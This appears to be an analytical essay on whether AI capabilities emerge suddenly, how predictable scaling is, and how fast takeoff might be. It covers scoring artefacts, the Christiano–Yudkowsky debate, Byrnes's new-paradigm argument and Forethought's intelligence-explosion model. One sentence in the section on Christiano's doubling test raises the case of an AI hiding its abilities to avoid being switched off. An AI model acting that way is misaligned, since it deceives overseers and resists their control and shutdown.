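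Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Their model is the fifty-step calculation with tokens for steps. If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is

$$\left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. For long answers this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens falls smoothly over the same range.

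"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump as models grew, but scoring the same answers by the number of wrong digits showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full or no credit for a multiple-choice answer. The two largest GPT-3 models available had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise anywhere in that 26-fold gap would also look like a jump.

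This is strong evidence about those arithmetic tests, but the threshold still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters in practice may be all or nothing.

### Thresholds in the skill

Changing the metric doesn't always remove the threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

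For the two exams, the team also measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount. This probability also began to rise only at about 2.2. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score just by being less confident in its wrong answers.

Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so these results show a change in slope, not a jump in level. Someone extrapolating from the flat part would not have predicted the start of progress, but would still have had time to watch the ability develop.

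Training the same model many times reveals a sharper kind of threshold. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any token of the answer.

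As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly, and only once models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer.

The team found a similar split in Qwen2.5, an open language model. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, retraining the model each time on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the text, the version with half a billion parameters scored either near zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, or at least 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at about the guessing rate or better. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability.

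These results again show that a forecast can be smooth even when the outcome is not. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some skill rises from 20 to 50 to 80 percent over three generations of models. Across many runs, the share of models with the skill rises steadily, but a company that trains one model per generation gets a model that either has the skill or lacks it.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when a capability suddenly appears. They studied Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive saved copies, which were usually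 less than 1 percent of the training run apart. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten models learned it.

The leap came when the model's attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. One head had to find the previous token and another had to find what to copy, and neither was enough alone. When the team transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version could also do much of the task. Averaging works badly here, as it did for the first nuclear bomb, because the parts are worth little until all of them are in place.

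The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. The experiments don't show that a complicated ability, such as running a research project, would appear suddenly. Such an ability probably draws on many skills, which a model may learn at different times.

That would also explain how the loss can be smooth when individual skills are not. In one of the team's artificial tasks, a model had to learn 16 rules, and the total loss fell in visible steps as it learned them. With many thousands of skills, the steps would blur into a smooth curve. The law of large numbers would then help predict the average, but not when a model will learn any particular skill.

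Recent reviews accept part of each side's case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but others appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

### Predicting an ability in advance

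A sudden change does less harm if someone can see it coming. The best case for prediction comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, who ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, they found that accuracy $Q$ follows

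$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training compute, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula has the same shape, with parameters in place of compute. Using runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the Apple team predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6.

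The curve fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore predicts how fast an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

Even that success may depend on the experimental set-up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance sometimes improved suddenly, but in other cases it was noisy, showed no trend, or got worse with scale. Performance on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, whose tests offered fewer answer choices.

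Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. If so, a better kernel or optimiser should affect ability only by changing the loss. Better data, however, can change a model's abilities even at the same loss, and Patel and Han attributed a larger efficiency gain to newer data than to newer training recipes. Premise 3 of the argument from accumulation is therefore weakest for improvements in data, which may be the largest source of efficiency gains.

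Snell and colleagues worked on the harder problem of predicting an ability while every available model still performs no better than chance. They fine-tuned weak models, training them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss than usual. The more examples they used, the higher the loss at which it appeared. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated back to almost none to estimate when ordinary models would acquire the ability.

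On four benchmarks the estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases the method worked with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would give about seven months' warning. But the team chose abilities that larger models were already known to have, and the method needs a set of examples to train on, so nobody can use it to predict an ability they haven't thought of.

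### People fill the gaps

Even if a model gains skills abruptly, its impact may grow smoothly, because it rarely works alone. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this argument to Yudkowsky in one of the 2021 MIRI conversations. He said that at any point people will do whatever AI can't yet do, so there shouldn't be many thresholds in its impact. He thought human culture had produced a sharp threshold only because no other intelligent species was around to teach us.

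Suppose a person checks each step of the fifty-step task and redoes the failures. The person redoes five steps per task with the 90 percent model, two or three with the 95 percent model, and one step in every two tasks with the 99 percent model. The person and model finish every task in all three cases, and the person's work shrinks smoothly, although the model's success rate without help jumps from 0.5 to 61 percent.

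This smoothing weakens as the human share approaches zero. Imagine a project in which AI works 100 times as fast as people, and people do everything it can't. Amdahl's law gives the speed of the whole:

| Share of the original work that AI does | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 9x |
| 99% | 50x |
| 100% | 100x |

If AI works about 100 times as fast as people, automating the first half of a project roughly doubles its speed, and so does automating the last hundredth. A single new model that raised the AI's share of the work from 90 to 100 percent would make the project run about eleven times faster. That final step would be even larger if the calculation included the time people spend checking and handing over work.

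Yudkowsky accepted something like Ngo's argument but drew a different conclusion. He expected early AI systems to add one new thing to industries that stayed mostly human, and to have little effect on GDP until AI was powerful enough to "bypass human economies entirely". In his view, people smooth the effects of AI by holding them back, and this will stop once AI no longer needs people.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how long AI would spend doing part of a scientist's job. Ngo expected AI to be better at research than the least able people before it reached general intelligence, and Yudkowsky doubted it. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun fit Ngo's view better, since they found real but mostly shallow improvements while people did the rest. But the speedrun is one narrow kind of research, and it doesn't show how long AI and people will share the work.

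Progress that is gradual for a professional chemist or programmer may be abrupt for an amateur. An expert can do the steps that the model gets wrong, so each improvement helps a little. A person with no expertise gets nothing from the model until it can do every step that they can't.

### Who can rely on smooth inputs

If the inputs are smooth but individual capabilities are not, the case for continuous progress is strongest for forecasters who track loss or an average over many tests. Loss has followed regular curves over many orders of magnitude, and the Apple results suggest that familiar benchmarks stay predictable for several-fold increases in compute, at least while the training recipe stays the same. These forecasters can largely ignore jumps in single skills, because the jumps average out.

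An institution's plans usually depend on specific capabilities, such as whether a model can run a hospital's billing without supervision or break into a bank's network from start to finish. The institution might be able to use smooth trends in inputs to estimate roughly which years to worry about, but not whether the change will take three years or arrive with one release. FrontierMath scores rose rapidly, and even if the underlying ability grew steadily, that would have been little help to anyone whose plans depended on those problems staying unsolved.

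Such an institution would need about 580 attempts at the fifty-step task to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success from the 90 percent model. If it marked every step separately, a single attempt would show about 45 correct steps. Marking steps gives early warning when reliability is rising gradually, but not when the model lacks one essential skill that it may acquire all at once.

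## What follows for takeoff and timeline forecasts

Premise 4 is that AI will keep improving through many small gains before and during the arrival of transformative AI. A long record of smooth progress supports this only if whatever made progress smooth will still be operating then. The disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is largely about whether it will.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts an exchange that shows why the record of past improvements may not be enough to forecast future progress. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern answered that such a trend consists of a series of methods, each of which improves quickly and then levels off, so it continues only if someone finds the next method. Go programs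 that relied on tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game, had stalled before AlphaGo combined it with neural networks. Anyone who had extrapolated the strength of Go programs was unknowingly relying on someone finding that new method.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed testing for a slow takeoff by whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years. If he is right, several years of very unusual change would come before the most extreme change.

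Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual takeoff is that weaker versions of a powerful technology usually come first and are already valuable. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. With many companies looking for such opportunities, few large gaps in capability should remain. Accumulated engineering improvements are the kind of progress this competition would produce. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

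In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to the essay passage by passage. He accepts that every powerful system has precursors but doubts that these precursors have a proportionate effect. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of what makes a human brain work but cannot build spaceships.

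Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology or science, while AI developers will select for usefulness and so won't leave easy gains unused. AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, rather than to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point that designs with wide abilities must exist close to much less capable ones, since a fairly small change to a brain that had evolved for life in the wild produced an animal that could build nuclear reactors. The example is good evidence that a jump is possible, but we can infer little from it about whether engineers, who take a different route, will make one.

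Gradual progress might still be quick. Alexander compares the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI research, which he dates from 1955, followed the same proportions, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but a year would be too short for the four-year doubling that Christiano expects.

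Christiano's test also measures economic output, and Yudkowsky expects much of what AI can do not to show up there. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up vaccination if testing and approval take most of the time. An AI that wants to avoid being switched off might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary economic growth is no evidence that AI is far from a threshold. The absence of a four-year doubling also wouldn't show that AI capability had jumped, because regulation could have prevented the doubling.

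### The reactor analogy

Christiano also argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the physics of a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let $k$ be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If $k$ is below 1, a single split leads to a limited total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

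That is 10 splits when $k$ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When $k$ is 1.001, the total has no limit, so a small, smooth change in $k$ can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. After 10,000 generations at 1.001, each original split would be causing about 22,000 new ones per generation.

For AI, $k$ would be the number of further improvements that each improvement lets an AI find by itself. Hundreds of small engineering gains could raise $k$ steadily from 0.9 to 1.1. A record of small gains therefore can't rule out Yudkowsky's threshold, and those gains might carry AI over it.

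The same formula gives some support to Christiano, because the total rises steeply before the threshold. Suppose $k$ rises by 0.1 a year. Five years before the threshold, AI would already be doubling the number of improvements that people find, and one year before, it would be multiplying that number by ten. Developers would notice increases this large. The amount of warning depends on how fast $k$ rises, and Yudkowsky thinks the interval between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month or even an hour. He gets the month by comparing human history with evolutionary time, which is very weak evidence about the pace of engineering.

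Alexander doubts that the analogy fits. A reactor has a threshold because it loses neutrons, but a discovery doesn't disappear after someone makes it. He therefore thinks that any AI able to keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense, and that what matters is whether each breakthrough takes more or less time than the last. He imagines that Elon Musk can edit his own brain and takes a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change might take longer, because Musk has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now a little smarter.

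Alexander also expects AI to take over research gradually. He suggests that in some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so an AI could do two-thirds of the research without being able to do it all. Yudkowsky's view requires a long stretch in which better AI helps very little, followed by a sudden change.

Most of the record of smooth progress favors neither Christiano's view nor Yudkowsky's, because both expected it. If each gives a 90 percent chance that next year's efficiency gains will be ordinary, an ordinary year doesn't change the relative odds of their views. Alexander found that they had great trouble agreeing on a prediction that would distinguish the two views. A growing contribution from AI to research and the wider economy would be better evidence, since Christiano's view requires it and Yudkowsky's doesn't.

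### Few improvements left after a new idea

Steven Byrnes starts from the same record of engineering improvements and reaches the opposite conclusion about takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes an older dispute about how much a new method can be improved. On one view, people applying machine learning to a problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. On the other, there are always thousands of improvements left, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together raise the method's efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

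Byrnes mostly holds the first view, which he associates with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. Christiano did not conclude from this that takeoff would be sudden, but Byrnes does, because he expects a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm.

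If thousands of improvements remain to be found when a new paradigm appears, its first versions will be weak and people will have years to watch them improve. If only a few remain, the first version that works at all may be close to the best possible one, which would mean a jump in capability if that best version is far more capable than any person. Byrnes thinks the modest gains in language-model training since the Transformer support the second scenario, though he calls the comparison weak evidence.

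In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the brain's cortex. It is made of about 100 million similar units, the instructions for building it fit into a rather small genome, and the same design has invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that developers would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence, and that one gaming GPU could train it.

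By Byrnes's account, millions of person-years of research separate the same two points in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. Ten thousand would need a century to do a million, so a fast takeoff of that kind requires AI to do most of the research. Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff without that help, even if the new AI never improves itself.

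The NanoGPT speedrun fits Byrnes's guess in one respect. At METR's rate of about 1,100 hours of work per doubling, the 31-fold speed-up works out to less than three person-years. Large gains can evidently come from little labour when experiments are small and cheap, as Byrnes expects them to be. But contestants borrowed much of that speed-up from other people's research, and they began with a design that thousands of people had already studied. Researchers working on a truly new paradigm would have no such stock of ideas, except perhaps from neuroscience, which Byrnes expects to help a lot.

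Ryan Greenblatt, who attributes smooth progress partly to the averaging of many gains, replied that a simple idea can still take years to develop. He wrote that the core of a modern language model would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, yet getting from the idea to today's models took many years. He expects the first versions of any new paradigm to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. Developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, which would connect the new method to the existing trend. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

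Greenblatt also used Go to estimate how quickly a system might pass through the human range. AlphaGo Zero gained roughly two to four standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects slower returns for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, once it matches top experts. The same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times as much computation, which would leave time for many smaller steps. He estimates that takeoff will take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

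Another reader argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many useful parts that engineers could also add one at a time. A third pointed out that this depends on the order in which people copy the parts. Someone who takes apart a steam engine and rebuilds it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes similarly expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until it is almost finished.

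AI Impacts is sceptical for a more general reason. People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. It would take the argument more seriously if it found that simple inventions often cause jumps and that intelligence is unusually simple. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and the wheeled suitcase, but too few to show that his case is likely.

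A shortage of remaining improvements could also slow takeoff. One reader of Byrnes's essay took the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that AI systems which automate research would soon run out of software gains and then have to wait for more chips. This is plausible if AI stays within the present paradigm. In Byrnes's scenario, where a new paradigm arrives, the same shortage leads to a sudden takeoff, so a forecaster has to judge how likely a new paradigm is.

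### How far one large gain moves a date

Many timeline forecasts estimate how much effective compute a future capability needs and when developers will have it. If training compute grows by a factor $c$ each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $a$, then effective compute grows by a factor $ca$. An unexpected gain $g$ brings the date forward by

$$\frac{\log g}{\log (ca)} \text{ years}$$

At a steady growth rate, an unexpected gain in effective compute saves the same amount of time however far away the capability is. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and an unexpected 10x gain saves about ten months. If compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the 10x gain saves about two years.

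| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithms | Time saved by a 10x gain | Time saved by a 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 10 months | 20 months |
| 5x | 1.3x | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| None | 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| None | 1.3x | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

A gain that would barely change a forecast made during a boom in computing could therefore greatly change one made after the boom ends. The last row uses Byrnes's estimate for better learning algorithms since 2018.

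While compute is growing quickly, a wrong estimate of the usual rate of progress can shift a forecast more than a sudden, one-time gain. Suppose a capability requires a million times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15x a year, with 5x from compute and 3x from algorithms, developers reach it in 5.1 years. If algorithms improve by only 1.3x a year, they reach it in 7.4 years. That delay of more than two years is larger than the time saved by a one-time 10x or even 100x gain at the faster rate. If algorithms instead began to improve 6x a year and kept doing so, the capability would arrive about a year earlier, a slightly larger effect than that of a single 10x gain.

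A large gain is also partly expected if the forecast already allows for such gains. Suppose the 3x average includes one 10x discovery every five years. When the discovery arrives, the forecast date moves about eight months earlier instead of ten, because the forecast had already counted a fifth of the gain. In each year without a discovery, the date moves two months later. A forecaster who adjusts the date only in discovery years will make the forecast increasingly too early.

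Forecasters also need to check what a figure such as 3x measures. One estimate of that size, which Byrnes accepts, measures the fall in the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. He attributes most of the fall to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. One reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that a better original lets a developer make a smaller copy with the same scores, so the cost can keep falling. If he is right, this 3x is partly a result of frontier progress, and using it to predict that progress is circular.

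### Forecasts that multiply two trends

Multiplying $c$ by $a$ assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate whatever happened to compute. Several forecasts and policy proposals make a similar assumption. A proposed international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence, which Forethought discusses, would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP and assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. GATE, the economic model of automation, also uses effective compute, though with a warning about its reliability. Byrnes thinks people have used the published halving times of six to eight months in forecasts, perhaps including AI 2027.

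If most past gains depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, the assumption fails in the cases where it matters most. With efficiency growing 3x a year, for example, after five years a training run at the proposed limit would match one about 240 times larger today. With the 13-month doubling time Forethought derives for fixed compute, it would match one only 25 times larger. The limit would hold back capabilities for much longer, and governments would have less reason to restrict research as well as compute, a measure the proposal calls controversial.

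By contrast, the result implies that algorithmic progress would be harder to slow under a plan called AI 2040. Forethought describes the plan as increasing the largest training runs from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{32}$ by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs make the advantage of scale-dependent methods more obvious. Suppose a new architecture only matched the old one's efficiency at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its advantage then grew at the rate that Forethought's figures give for the Transformer over the LSTM. At $10^{32}$ FLOP, it would be about 100 times as efficient.

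Forethought argues that forecasters who expect compute to stop growing may need to correct their estimates of algorithmic progress either up or down. Past rates of discovery would be a fair guide to future ones if all discoveries came from one fixed pool. But if each level of compute opens a new pool, past rates reflect only the pools that researchers have already explored, and nobody knows how rich the next one is. A world that stopped expanding its data centres at $10^{32}$ FLOP might have many more discoveries to make than one that stopped at $10^{27}$.

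Reasoning models are a possible example. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and Forethought thinks this has probably caused the largest single improvement of the last few years. The method can only reward successes, so it does little for a model that almost never succeeds. Some evidence suggests that small models also stop improving much sooner than large ones under this training. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale but knows of no conclusive experiment. A forecast based on the loss before this stage of training would leave out the improvement it produces.

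### When AI does the research

AI Impacts wasn't persuaded by the general argument for an intelligence explosion, because feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It said it might change its mind if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers such a model for a scenario in which AI can do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stays fixed.

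Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort. Progress accelerates if software improves faster than the required research effort grows. Forethought concludes from past data that software probably does improve faster.

The equation that METR uses for the speedrun shows why this condition matters. There, $A$ is the level of efficiency, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. When AI does the research on fixed chips, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

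$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\,1-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if $\beta$ is below 1 and slows down if $\beta$ is above 1. One can estimate $\beta$ by dividing the past growth rate of research effort by that of efficiency. For example, if research effort had doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 6, the estimate would be 0.5.

Suppose also that the first doubling after full automation takes two months. The time needed for ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, depends heavily on $\beta$:

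| Value of $\beta$ | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes 29% less time | 6.6 months |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 20 months |
| 1.5 | Takes 41% more time | 12.5 years |

No single improvement has to be large in any of these cases. If each raised efficiency by 4.6 percent, the average in the speedrun, a thousandfold gain would take about 154 of them. In the first case, the improvements would arrive every 31 hours on average, and every four hours by the last doubling. A chart of efficiency would have no jump, and all four premises of the argument from accumulation could be true. Forethought stresses that its conclusion depends only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not on jumps.

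The weak point is the estimate of how fast software improves. Forethought chose a doubling time of about six months, a compromise between Ho and colleagues' eight months for training and an informal estimate of just under four months for the cost of running language models. The second figure also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Rates in other fields varied enormously. Training for image recognition became twice as efficient every 16 months, while training for the video game Dota did so every 25 days. In a broader survey of algorithms for large problems, almost half of the types had barely improved in decades.

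Ho and colleagues measured progress while compute was growing, but a software explosion on fixed chips would have to happen without that growth. Replacing the six-month figure with the later 13-month one raises $\beta$ in the illustration from 0.5 to 1.08, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Ten doublings would then take 26 months even if the first still took only two. The correction is rough because the 13-month figure covers only training, leaving out the compute needed to run AI researchers and any improvements to finished models. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements to finished models often helped as much in particular areas as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about 100-fold. It also thinks that new abilities, which are much harder to measure, may have mattered more than efficiency.

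Two practical obstacles could slow the loop. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Each new generation of AI may also take months to train. Forethought answers that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could become faster as software improves. But training runs would get shorter only if developers used some of each gain for speed instead of putting all of it into larger models.

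Training time could also turn a series of small improvements into a jump. If a developer trains a new model every three months and efficiency has doubled three times since the last one, the AI researchers' effective compute increases eightfold when the new model replaces the old one.

Forethought's evidence that AI can do this research is limited. By early 2025, the best systems could beat human experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but people did better when they had longer. Even if AI took over the rest of the work gradually, the time for preparation could be short. Alexander says one advantage of a slow takeoff is the chance to test slightly weaker AI before dangerous AI exists. But in the fastest case in the table, the system with half the final efficiency would have a successor in less than three days. Forethought therefore recommends putting technical safeguards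 in place before automating AI research. It also recommends monitoring companies' research progress and the most powerful systems they use internally, because rules based on the amount of hardware could miss most of the change.
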